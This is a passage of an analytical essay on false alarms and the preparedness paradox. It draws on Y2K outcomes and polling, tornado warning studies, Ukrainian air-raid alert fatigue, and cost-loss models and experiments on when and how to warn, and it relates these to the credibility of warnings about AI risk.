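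Defenders have a harder time explaining custom software, because nobody else could have accidentally repaired a billing program that a company had written itself. But many small firms had little custom software at risk. A survey in BankersOnline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable* found that nine in ten had critical software less than two years old, and the federation's researcher, quoted by CNN Money (1999), expected relatively few to suffer from faults in their own programs. Small firms had few problems in January 2000, which is therefore weak evidence about a bank running programs from the 1970s. But it does suggest that the forecasts of mass small-business failure were too high and could have been corrected a year earlier with information already available.

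A small firm could sensibly wait to fix its systems until they failed, an approach known as "fix on failure", because larger organisations had already paid to find the faults and develop the tools. If those organisations had waited too, thousands of systems could have failed in the same week, with too few programmers to repair them. This justifies early work on old, shared and critical systems, but not the time people spent checking fax machines and microwave ovens.

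### How to read a quiet outcome

The International Y2K Cooperation Center faced the preparedness paradox when it reported on its own work. It wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known" because people had dealt with the most critical problems. That may be true, but a consultant who had sold useless repairs could say the same, since his clients' computers would also have kept working.

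Under Bayes' rule, a January 2000 without major failures is stronger evidence that the threat was exaggerated when it comes from an organisation that made no repairs. Suppose an unrepaired organisation had a 60% chance of a major failure if the threat was serious and a 2% chance if it was exaggerated. It would then avoid a major failure 40% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. If thorough repairs prevent 95% of major failures, a repaired organisation would avoid one 97% of the time if the threat was serious and 99.9% if it was exaggerated, so its quiet January barely helps to tell the two apart.

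| Organisations with no major failure | Belief that the threat was serious, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| One, thoroughly repaired | 49% |
| Five, thoroughly repaired | 46% |
| One, unrepaired | 29% |
| Five, unrepaired | 1% |
| Five, unrepaired, but other people's patches removed five-sixths of the danger | 38% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the patches. If there had been no patches, five unprepared organisations having no trouble would almost settle the question in the sceptics' favour, but with patches the same result leaves it open. The calculation also treats the five as independent, which five countries using the same software would not be.

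Scoop's *Survey shows smooth start to the new millennium* (2000) reports that none of nearly 100 large New Zealand businesses open on 1 January had a Y2K problem that kept it from operating normally. Large firms had mostly done their repairs, so this result is what either side would have predicted. Other kinds of evidence can separate the two readings:

- Unprepared comparison groups are useful if they faced the same danger as everyone else and nobody else protected them. Small firms with new software fail the first condition, and countries that received patches partly fail the second.
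- Faults found before the date show that a danger existed, provided that the tester also established what would have happened next. A locked car plant is better evidence than a wrong date on a printout.
- Near misses are cases where harm had begun, or was about to, and someone stopped it. The Tasmanian aluminium plant is the clearest example.
- Residual failures should cluster among those who skipped the repairs if the repairs were doing the work. The CyberCash merchants fit this pattern. How bad such failures were also indicates what wider neglect would have cost.

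On this evidence, Y2K was a real threat, but not one that nearly caused society to collapse. Unrepaired faults could have caused serious harm in hospitals, payment systems and some factories, as the wrong Down's syndrome results show. The predictions about embedded chips, small firms and less prepared countries were much too pessimistic. Quiggin accepts that programmers in large organisations fixed many bugs, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the spending went to systems that did not need it.

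### What the public concluded

Americans had become less worried well before 1 January 2000. The share who expected major problems fell from 34% in December 1998 to 7% a year later, according to Gallup's *American Concern About Y2K Continues to Drop* (1999). Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports that on 28 December 1999, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction. In that poll, 70% thought major problems were likely in other countries.

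There was no immediate backlash. CBS News polled 707 adults on 2 January 2000, the day before most businesses reopened. Only 1% had experienced any problem, yet 63% thought that the time and effort spent on repairs had prevented problems, while 32% thought that the problems had not been serious to begin with. Respondents may have been crediting the authorities in general, because they answered almost identically about terrorism: 59% thought that government precautions had prevented attacks over the New Year, and 32% that the threat had not been serious.

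The balance looked very different by January 2024, when YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about the bug. 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" and 14% "a serious problem which was effectively managed". The two polls are not directly comparable, because YouGov combined exaggeration and waste in one answer and its youngest respondents had been about five years old in 1999. The difference is still large enough to suggest that people remembered the fuss but not the repairs. Even so, more respondents approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem, so thinking the threat exaggerated did not necessarily mean condemning those who had responded to it.

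None of these polls reported whether people would believe the next warning about computers. The Senate committee expected Y2K to make specialists more alert to similar faults, such as the one due in 2038, when older Unix systems will run out of room to count the seconds since 1970. The Conversation says Unix engineers are well aware of that problem. But unlike most of the public, they know what the Y2K repairs found.

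In notes on research into Y2K, Umpleby describes a loss of credibility for reassurances rather than warnings. The government's optimistic reports became less credible once it had made preventing panic a goal, although they turned out to be right.

Others have used Y2K as an argument against experts. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, writes that self-described global warming sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K warnings before the date, then regularly mocked those warnings as soon as it had passed. He dates the first commentary by the IPA, an Australian think tank, to 15 January 2000. According to The Conversation, anti-vaccination activists use Y2K in the same way. But these people already rejected what climate scientists or doctors told them, so their use of Y2K does not show that it made anyone trust experts less. To find out, researchers would have needed to ask the same people before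 and after 2000 how much they trusted such warnings.

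## Tornado and air-raid warnings: what repeated false alarms did, 2009 to 2023

American tornado warnings make it possible to compare people who have lived through many false alarms with people who have lived through few, which nobody did after Y2K. Forecasters issue these warnings often, and the National Weather Service records which ones came true. Trainor and colleagues put the share of false alarms at 74% over five years, and Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, put it at about 75%.

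A tornado warning does not count as a hit if the tornado passes just outside the warned area, arrives after the warning expires, or cannot be confirmed.

The false alarm ratio also varies widely from place to place, partly because of differences in radar coverage. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed in the south-eastern states lived in counties where every tornado warning of the previous five years had been false, while about 1% lived in counties with no false alarms. Cho and Kurdzo found in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (2019) that forecasters detect more tornadoes and issue fewer false alarms where radar covers more of the sky in finer detail. Few people choose where to live based on radar coverage, so comparing counties is a little like running an experiment, though an imperfect one, because places with poor radar may also get later or vaguer warnings.

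### Deaths and injuries

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter examined whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 harmed more people where the local false alarm ratio was higher. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, in this case factors such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came.

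Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the difference between an average area and a noticeably worse one, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The estimates varied with how the local area was defined and which years were counted, but the effect appeared in all of them. The national share of false alarms fell over the period, which by the same estimates reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

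Nobody recorded what people did when the warnings came, so Simmons and Sutter inferred a cry-wolf effect from the casualties, and acknowledged that this was indirect. Their regression could not control for unrecorded differences between areas, so the figures would look the same if areas with many false alarms were more dangerous for some other reason.

### What people did when the warning came

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned randomly chosen households within a month of 17 events, most of them tornadoes, and completed 804 interviews. Respondents said what they had done when warned, how often they thought false alarms happened in their area, and what "false alarm" meant to them. The researchers then looked up each county's official false-alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

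People reported far fewer false alarms than the Weather Service recorded. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The low ratings may partly reflect timing, since a tornado had just struck in at least 14 of the 17 places. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict a person's rating, but people who trusted their local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms.

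People's actions, however, were related to the official false-alarm ratio. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action. If half the people in one county acted on a warning, about 45% would act in an otherwise similar county whose ratio was ten points higher. The association was stronger for sheltering. Among people who either sheltered or did nothing, if half sheltered in the first county, 38% would shelter in the second. The perceived ratio did not predict action.

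Trainor and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective action, but they urged significant caution about it. They called only landlines, and only 11% of the sampled numbers led to an interview. Of those who answered, 31% were over 65, compared with 13% of the local population.

The small number of places is a bigger problem. The 804 people lived in 17 areas, so there were at most 17 different official false-alarm ratios to compare, and any other difference between those areas could have produced the result. Storm strength is an obvious candidate, because it is not on the list of factors the researchers allowed for. Two of the 17 events, in Tulsa and Denver, were false alarms. People there may have done little because the sky did not look threatening, while the same false alarm raised the county's ratio for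 that year. That would link high ratios to inaction even if nobody had lost any faith in warnings.

### Trust, and a survey that found the opposite

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) modelled how both kinds of error affect trust in the National Weather Service, and how that trust affects what people say they would do in a future tornado. False alarms and missed events both lowered trust, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond. Staying silent to protect credibility therefore also lowers trust if a disaster follows.

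The last step is the weak point because the tornado was hypothetical, and people who say they would ignore a warning may still run for the basement when they hear the siren. Causation in the first step may also go the other way. Trainor and colleagues point out that distrust of forecasters may lead people to notice more errors.

The largest of these studies found no cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys in 12 south-eastern states in July and August 2016, with 4,162 respondents, and used each person's postcode to find the official false-alarm record for their county. On average, people guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87%. Their guesses had almost no correlation with the true rates (0.01).

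The official false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Based on the published margins of error, a ten-point rise in the ratio could have raised the odds of acting or lowered them by at most about 6%, well short of the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action, with about 8% higher odds for every ten points. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and leave it for later research. They also asked people how false alarms affected them. 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% agreed that it made them more critical of those warnings. 55% agreed that they would look for more information before acting, which may be almost as dangerous as disbelief when somebody has ten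 minutes to reach shelter. Many people evidently agreed with more than one of these statements.

Few people seemed to resent the inconvenience. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, and anger did not change. Embarrassment, which Mackie thought could follow from having believed a false alarm, rose by only 0.1 points. Of the people who explained why they had not acted, 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

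The survey's respondents were recalling a past tornado, possibly from years earlier, and the storms people remember are likely to have been frightening. Their answers are therefore better evidence about warnings that came with an obvious storm than about ambiguous warnings, where a cry-wolf effect would be easiest to see.

### Why the record and the reputation differ

The results are inconsistent. The Nebraska study, by Jauernic and Van den Broeke (2017), surveyed undergraduates, and Lim and colleagues contrast its findings with their own.

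| Study | Where the official ratio was higher | Where people thought the ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No difference in action |
| Jauernic and Van den Broeke | No result reported | Less likely to seek shelter |
| Lim and colleagues | No difference in action | Slightly more protective action |

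One possible explanation is that people count near misses as hits. If a warned storm tears the roof off a barn without producing a tornado, or the tornado touches down in the next town, the Weather Service records a false alarm, but a resident may think the warning was fair. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of people defined a false alarm as a justified warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% defined it as a warning given without good cause, and a few of these thought forecasters had lied. About 2% said there was no such thing as a tornado false alarm. People who use the term only for baseless warnings will report few false alarms.

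Forgiving near misses explains why people's guesses of the false-alarm rate are too low, but not why they are unrelated to the actual rate. If everybody forgave near misses, guesses would still be higher in a county where 95% of warnings were false than in one where 60% were. Some people also judge warnings more harshly than the Weather Service does. A warning can cover a large area, and a resident who saw nothing may call it false even though a tornado struck at the other end.

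A simpler reason is that people get too few warnings to learn the false-alarm ratio. The average respondent's county had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Unlike the students in Bliss's laboratory, a resident whose county gets two or three warnings a year, and who sleeps through one and is away for another, cannot tell whether the ratio is 75% or 95%. Asked for a number in a survey, such a person probably answers from a general impression of the forecasters. That would explain the link with trust that Trainor and colleagues found.

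It is harder to explain how a false-alarm ratio that people do not know could change what they do. They may have learned from experience that warnings are often false, without being able to put a figure on it. They may also follow local habits that false alarms have changed, for example if a supervisor who has cleared a factory floor six times for nothing stops doing it. Both explanations are plausible, but these studies tested neither. Alternatively, the official ratio may reflect some other difference between places that affects how people respond. That is a serious possibility for the comparison of 17 areas and a smaller one for the nationwide casualty figures.

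The odd result in the south-east may arise because sheltering makes people more aware of false alarms. A family that goes to the basement at every warning remembers each wasted trip, while one that stays put may never find out whether the warning was right. The more cautious family would then report both more false alarms and more sheltering. Some people also choose high numbers for every question, which could add to the effect. Respondents who rated false alarms as more frequent did not rate the alerts as any less accurate, though they should have if both ratings came from the same memory of past warnings.

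Differences between regions could explain part of the disagreement. The south-east has frequent, weak and short-lived tornadoes, and most American tornado deaths occur there, so people may have learned to act on warnings even when a tornado is unlikely. Only five of the 17 events that Trainor and colleagues studied were in the south-eastern states. But the two surveys also differed in their dates, their questions and how long after the storm they were done, and the later one took place after people had begun to receive alerts on their phones. Isolating the effect of region would require asking both populations the same questions after similar storms.

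A high false alarm ratio probably reduces protective action against tornadoes somewhat. The best evidence is the casualty study, which covers many areas over 19 years and does not rely on anyone's memory. The survey results differ too much to show how large the effect is.

### What it cost to reduce false alarms

Forecasters began trying to reduce false alarms before researchers agreed on their effects. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one survey found that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent, and the tornado researcher Harold Brooks cites this as a key reason for the effort. The share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance fell from 75% to 58%.

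Assuming one warning for each tornado detected, the two percentages imply that for every 100 tornadoes, forecasters in 2011 would have issued about 203 false alarms and missed 25 tornadoes. In 2015 they would have issued about 135 false alarms and missed 42, which is roughly four fewer false alarms for each additional tornado missed.

Accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms could be reasonable if the missed tornadoes were harmless. An emergency manager in Minnesota told the newspaper that not all of them were a concern, because the weakest tornadoes were the hardest to warn of. But Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives by trading a better false alarm ratio for poorer detection, or the reverse. Lim and colleagues go further and advise forecasters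 who are undecided about a warning to issue it.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The tornado surveys relied on what people said they did. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) instead used location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of those connected in Ukraine, to measure responses to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent between March and September 2022. For each alert, the study compared movement in the ten minutes before it with movement in the half hour after.

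People moved quickly when an alert sounded in the spring, but by late summer they moved much less. The researchers tested three explanations for the decline.

The researchers tested two other explanations for the decline. One was that people were going down to nearby basements instead of running across town. Their phones would then have shown a drop in altitude after each alert. The phones did show this in the first months, but by late summer the drop had shrunk to almost nothing. The other was that people had begun to follow the official advice to stay indoors with two walls between themselves and the street. But the researchers found the same decline in phones that were away from home or already on the move, whose owners could not easily have been doing that.

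The second explanation was the cry-wolf effect. If false alarms were the cause, the response should have fallen less in places where fewer recent alerts had been false. Van Dijcke and colleagues split the alerts in half by the local share of false alarms over the previous 14 days, and again over 7 and 3 days. The response fell about as much in the half with fewer false alarms as in the half with more.

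The remaining explanation was habituation, which the researchers call alert fatigue. People respond less to a signal that is repeated often enough, whether or not it proves right. The researchers measured how long each area had spent under alert during the previous three weeks. Early in the war this made no difference, but later the response fell further in areas that had spent more time under alert. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue, not false alarms, was the main cause of the decline.

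Their test of false alarms is good but not decisive, because it classifies alerts by what happened in the area, not by what each resident saw. An alert can count as true for a large region when a missile hits one building there, but a family 80 kilometres away may still feel that it went to the cellar for nothing. If nearly every alert felt false to nearly everyone, comparing areas by their official records would not reveal a cry-wolf effect.

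People may also have stopped going to shelters without believing the alerts any less. Spending an hour in a cellar is easy once but much harder on the tenth night without sleep, so the cost-loss ratio rises as the alerts go on. USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency, reported that Ukrainians had heard more than 25,000 sirens by the end of May 2023, or about 1,680 a month across the country. Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026) reports that more Ukrainians now sleep through night attacks or put off going to a shelter "for a few more minutes".

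The alerts were still worth sending. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that without them, civilian casualties would have been 35% to 45% higher than recorded, and that a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. These estimates assume that the link between movement and casualties in the early months held later on.

Nationwide warnings could also partly reverse the decline. When the government added one, based on credible intelligence, before occasions such as Independence Day, people responded about 50% more strongly to the local alerts than to similar ones at around the same time. People who had tired of the alerts would still act when given a specific reason to think one was different. But the government used nationwide warnings sparingly, and the study cannot show whether they would have kept working if they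 had become routine.

### A controlled experiment and a faulty siren

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment, published in 2023, by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues. They could choose who received false alarms, which researchers cannot do in the field. Participants went through ten seasons, each either normal or extreme. Before each season, they saw a forecast and decided how many of their points to spend on protection. Some participants got forecasts prone to false alarms, some got forecasts prone to missing extreme seasons, and others got more accurate ones.

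People who received false alarms spent less on protection than people who received accurate forecasts, and differences in region or weather could not explain this cry-wolf effect. People whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season. Both kinds of error therefore made people rely less on the forecaster.

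Harm is less likely after a warning from a source with many false alarms, so participants who spent less were not necessarily making a mistake. They also had only points to lose and, like Bliss's students, could learn the source's record in one sitting.

The town of Carnation in Washington State lies below a dam, and in July 2020 a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents fled into a traffic jam before learning that workers had set off the alarm by accident. Seven more false alarms followed over four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody joined him. One resident, who had expected to die during the 2020 alarm, said that if the siren sounded again she would wait to find out whether it was real.

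One would most expect a cry-wolf effect in conditions like Carnation's. Human error and a faulty warning system caused the false alarms, which continued after the first had been explained, and no dam failure had ever followed a siren. By contrast, a false tornado warning usually accompanies a real storm.

### How far the weather evidence applies to AI

JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the south-eastern surveys, told Nautilus that the response to tornado warnings in a region used to them may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning of an unprecedented dam failure. His caution applies even more to AI. After a false tornado warning, people may question the forecaster's skill, but they still believe that tornadoes exist. When a predicted date for dangerous AI passes uneventfully, many people will also question whether the danger is real. AI researchers may therefore be shown less tolerance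 than weather forecasters.

Weather warnings are also local and quickly checked. Within an hour or so, a family knows whether a tornado struck its street. A forecast that AI will reach some level of capability by 2027 applies to everybody at once and takes years to check, and people may still disagree about whether AI reached that level. Such forecasts are few and often share the same assumptions, so the public is even less likely to learn their actual false alarm ratio than residents of a county with 13 warnings in five years are to learn theirs.

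A tornado warning comes from one official source, so people know whom to blame when it is wrong, and the same office will issue the next one. AI warnings come from company heads, academics, campaigners and anonymous forum users, who contradict one another. A listener who cannot remember who gave which date may trust all of them less after one wrong warning. A listener who has lost faith in one source can also turn to another, as hurricane evacuees in South Carolina did when they preferred television to their governor as a source.

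Tornado warnings and AI safety warnings also call for different responses, so evidence that people keep sheltering after false alarms is weak evidence that politicians will keep listening. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, and a frightened person may do it even while doubting the warning. Building support for a law or a treaty takes years and requires other people to agree, and sceptical legislators have no similar reflex that would lead them to vote for a costly bill.

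The gap between record and reputation probably carries over to AI warnings. If people who receive official warnings about their own homes do not know how often those warnings are false, few will know how often a given AI researcher has been wrong. They will judge the researcher by whether they trust them and by what they think the researcher predicted. A forecaster could therefore lose credibility despite an excellent record or keep it despite a poor one.

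The Ukrainian evidence suggests that repeated warnings also carry a risk of fatigue, which better forecasting would not remove. People there grew tired of alerts even in the places with fewer false alarms. Someone who hears every month for five years that AI may soon be catastrophic could stop paying attention without ever deciding that the warnings were false. The comparison is loose, because reading a news story takes much less effort than spending a night in a cellar, so fatigue with AI warnings may set in more slowly.

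## Models and experiments on when to warn and how to word it, 2004 to 2026

Anyone who issues warnings has to decide how likely a danger must be before warning people, and what to tell them. Researchers have mostly used equations to study when to warn, and laboratory games to study the wording. In the games, unlike in the tornado surveys, the experimenter knows exactly how many false alarms each person received.

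### The basic rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the danger has probability p. People who take the precaution pay C whatever happens, while people who do not take it lose pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

C/L is the cost-loss ratio, which was 5% for the shopkeeper. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 100, people should act whenever the probability of the danger is above 1%, even though most of the warnings they act on may be false alarms.

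Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. They assume that answering the boy's call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and that a wolf causes a loss of $600, or three sheep worth $200 each. The cost is 10% of the loss, so the boy should call whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and as many as nine in ten of his calls could be false alarms. But the villagers stopped responding when only about two in three had been false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

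### Listeners who lose patience with false alarms

The basic rule assumes that everyone obeys every warning. Roulston and Smith replace this with a compliance rate, q, which is the share of people who act on a warning. The average cost when a warning goes out is then

qC + (1 − q)pL,

because some people pay for the precaution and the rest run the risk. Compliance depends on w, the lowest probability at which the forecaster will issue a warning:

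q = w^λ.

A higher warning threshold w means fewer false alarms and therefore more compliance. The exponent λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone complies and the best threshold is again the cost-loss ratio. If λ is 1, a forecaster with a 30% threshold gets 30% compliance.

Suppose that λ is 1, that precautions cost almost nothing, and that forecasts of every probability from 0% to 100% are equally common. If a forecaster warns whenever the probability is at least w, a share 1 − w² of disasters follow a warning and a share w of people act on it, so warnings prevent a share w(1 − w²) of all losses. With a threshold of 1%, nearly every disaster follows a warning, but only 1% of people listen. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. A third of disasters then come without a warning, and 58% of people act on the warnings for the other two thirds, which prevents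 about 38% of all losses.

Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the basic rule, since precautions against a storm usually cost much less than the damage. Roulston and Smith point out that imperfect compliance could justify it. But they chose λ = 1 for simplicity and describe the real relationship between compliance and the threshold as poorly understood, so the close match with 58% is not evidence that imperfect compliance does justify it.

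Raising the warning threshold helps most when people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ at 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the average cost by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%. By the same formula, compliance rises from about 40% to 79%, while only 9% of disasters happen without a warning.

This gain requires a forecaster who often has good reason to be confident. The best threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5% when events were rare, so that most forecasts gave a low probability, or when listeners were very intolerant. Very intolerant listeners respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can rarely give. If a forecaster never has grounds for more than a 10% chance, waiting until he is 60% sure cannot earn compliance, because he would never issue a warning.

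### Trust that rises and falls

Roulston and Smith's listeners respond to the forecaster's policy, but their compliance does not change from one warning to the next. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community that learns from each one. In their main version,

preparedness = 0.5 × memory + 0.5 × trust,

and both memory and trust lie between 0 and 1. Memory of past floods jumps after a damaging flood and fades by 2.8% a year when there is none. Trust in the warning system rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. A year with neither a warning nor a flood leaves trust unchanged. When a warning comes before a flood, the remaining damage is

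damage without a warning × 0.2^preparedness.

A fully prepared community therefore suffers 20% of the damage that a completely unprepared one does. Five false alarms in a row would lower trust by 0.5 and preparedness by 0.25, making the next flood about 50% more damaging.

In one of the simulations, a series of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. A severe flood in year 452 then did more damage than in an older version of the model that left trust out, even though the forecaster had correctly warned of it.

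Sawada and colleagues call this the "implicit cost" of a false alarm, in addition to the cost of the wasted precaution. In the older version of the model, the best policy was to warn at almost any probability if precautions were free. Once the model included trust, forecasters did better by avoiding false alarms even when precautions were free.

Trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare, because people there forget past floods and forecasters have few chances to regain trust after an error. The best threshold for issuing a warning was higher if false alarms damaged trust much more than missed floods did, particularly when the forecasts were accurate.

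The model assumes a cry-wolf effect, so it cannot be evidence that one exists. Sawada and colleagues had no data on how much weight to give memory and trust, and chose equal weights because they were the easiest to interpret. In the model, a false alarm reduces trust by the same amount whether the forecaster gave the flood a 41% chance or a 99% chance, so it leaves out any effect that careful wording might have. Taken literally, the model implies that when a danger has never occurred, trust can only fall until it does, because people have no memory of it and no earlier warning of it has come true.

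### What a stricter rule gains and misses

A simplified, invented example shows the trade-off. Compliance starts at 80%, and each false alarm removes 5% of what remains, so after n false alarms it is 0.8 × 0.95^n. A watcher who warns of dangers with a 2% chance raises 49 false alarms for each true one, so compliance has fallen to about 6.5% by the time the danger arrives. A watcher who warns only of dangers with a 10% chance raises nine false alarms for each true one, which leaves compliance at about 50%.

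But the stricter watcher doesn't warn about the fainter signs, some of which come before real disasters. Suppose that over several years there are 50 signs of danger that each have a 2% chance of leading to disaster, and ten that each have a 10% chance. Each group would then lead to one disaster on average. A precaution costs 1 and a disaster costs 100, so without warnings each household would lose 200 on average. The table shows the average cost to a household under each rule, including precautions.

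| What happens to compliance | Warn of every sign | Warn only at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 80% | 88 | 128 |
| It falls by 5% per false alarm, and the disasters can come at any point | 164 | 142 |
| It falls by 5% per false alarm, and the disasters come last | 207 | 156 |

If false alarms do not reduce compliance, the watcher should warn about faint signs too, because a stricter rule of warning only about stronger signs misses one disaster. If each false alarm reduces compliance by 5%, the stricter rule leads to smaller total losses. If the disasters come after the false alarms, warning about every sign is even worse than never warning, because the early precautions are wasted and people have stopped listening by the time the disasters happen.

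The choice therefore depends on how quickly compliance falls. If the disasters can come at any point, the two rules work about equally well when each false alarm reduces compliance by 2%. The watcher should warn of everything if compliance falls more slowly than that, and hold back if it falls faster. The tornado studies disagree too much to show whether real people's compliance falls by more or less than 2% per false alarm.

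### Katja Grace's defence of frequent warnings

Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2026 that people should raise the alarm quite a few times for every real danger. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering an alarm, then stopping one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. Grace notes that the boy was lying, but people now use "crying wolf" for sincere alarm about anything that turns out well. She suspects that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they fear the movement will lose its credibility before a bigger danger comes.

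Grace accepts that her argument could excuse an alarmist, since the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence against a warning that gave it a low probability. She proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them.

Her arithmetic gives the basic rule, which holds as long as listeners keep responding to warnings. If they overreact to false alarms, someone with a warning has some reason to save credibility for when it matters most. One answer is to criticise the overreaction instead of planning around it, which might change habits over many years, but anyone who raises an alarm tomorrow will face listeners who still overreact.

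Another objection applies even if everyone is rational. Suppose the shepherd has a cost-loss ratio of 1 to 100, while his neighbours, who own none of the sheep, have a ratio of 1 to 10. At a 5% chance of a wolf, he is right to call and they are right to stay in bed. If he then sees fresh tracks and thinks the chance is 50%, his call sounds the same, so they stay in bed again. AI warnings have this problem too, because a company that would have to delay a product pays far more for the precaution than the campaigner who asks for the delay.

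If the shepherd stated the probability of a wolf, each neighbour could compare it with their own costs, which is why Roulston and Smith favour probability forecasts. A forecaster who announces only that a storm is coming has already assumed what precautions cost other people and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

Stating a probability works only if listeners understand it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story posted on a forum, the villagers find no wolf after the boy's first warning and conclude that his probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. But even if each warning carries exactly a 5% chance of a wolf, there is about an even chance that none will appear in the first 13 warnings.

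### Advice with and without a probability

In laboratory experiments, people do use the number, at least when they make the same decision many times. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads with salt. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in detail. Salting cost $1,000 of imaginary money, and leaving the roads untreated cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. The analysis covered 354 psychology students, who each made 60 decisions and could win a small cash prize.

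Most participants saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt. The computer recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the participant's group. Half of the participants who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

A compliance score of 1.00 in the table means participants agreed with the advice only as often as people who had never seen it. Participants rated their trust in the forecast from 1 to 6.

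| Advice to salt at | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Compliance: advice only / with probability | Trust: advice only / with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 / 1.06 | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 / 1.20 | 2.4 / 2.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 / 1.23 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

People followed the advice more closely at the 20% and 30% thresholds than at 10%, which is a cry-wolf effect. The false alarm ratio was lowest at 40%, but the advice had no influence there. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes may have discouraged people from following the advice.

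Trust, however, was highest at the 40% threshold, where the advice was the worst of the four. Someone who followed it exactly would have lost an average of $1,138 a night, compared with $920 at the 20% threshold. Raising the threshold may therefore win a forecaster more trust but leave people worse off.

Among people who saw only advice, Roulston and Smith's remedy of raising the threshold above the cost-loss ratio, here from 20% to 30%, had no statistically significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold did more, raising compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cutting the average nightly cost from $1,050 to $991. But salting every night regardless of the forecast would have cost $1,000, so participants who saw the probability did only slightly better than that, and those who saw only advice did worse.

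Other researchers cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Sawada and colleagues say it found no evidence that a lower false alarm ratio significantly increases compliance. That description is fair for the step from 20% to 30%, but not for the step from 10% to 20%. The false alarm ratio varied only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a source that was wrong 20% or 95% of the time.

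In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc found that adding probabilities increased trust, even when he made the forecasts less accurate. When the less accurate forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a forecaster's early errors could matter more than later ones, which is a reason to state the uncertainty from the start.

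### When the forecast tells people to change course

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, paid students to play a 100-round game. In each round, players could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. The probability of the loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Protection cost some players 75 tokens and others 25, so without a forecast the first group was better off taking the risk and the second was better off paying. Players received the probability for that round, a recommendation based on it, both, or neither.

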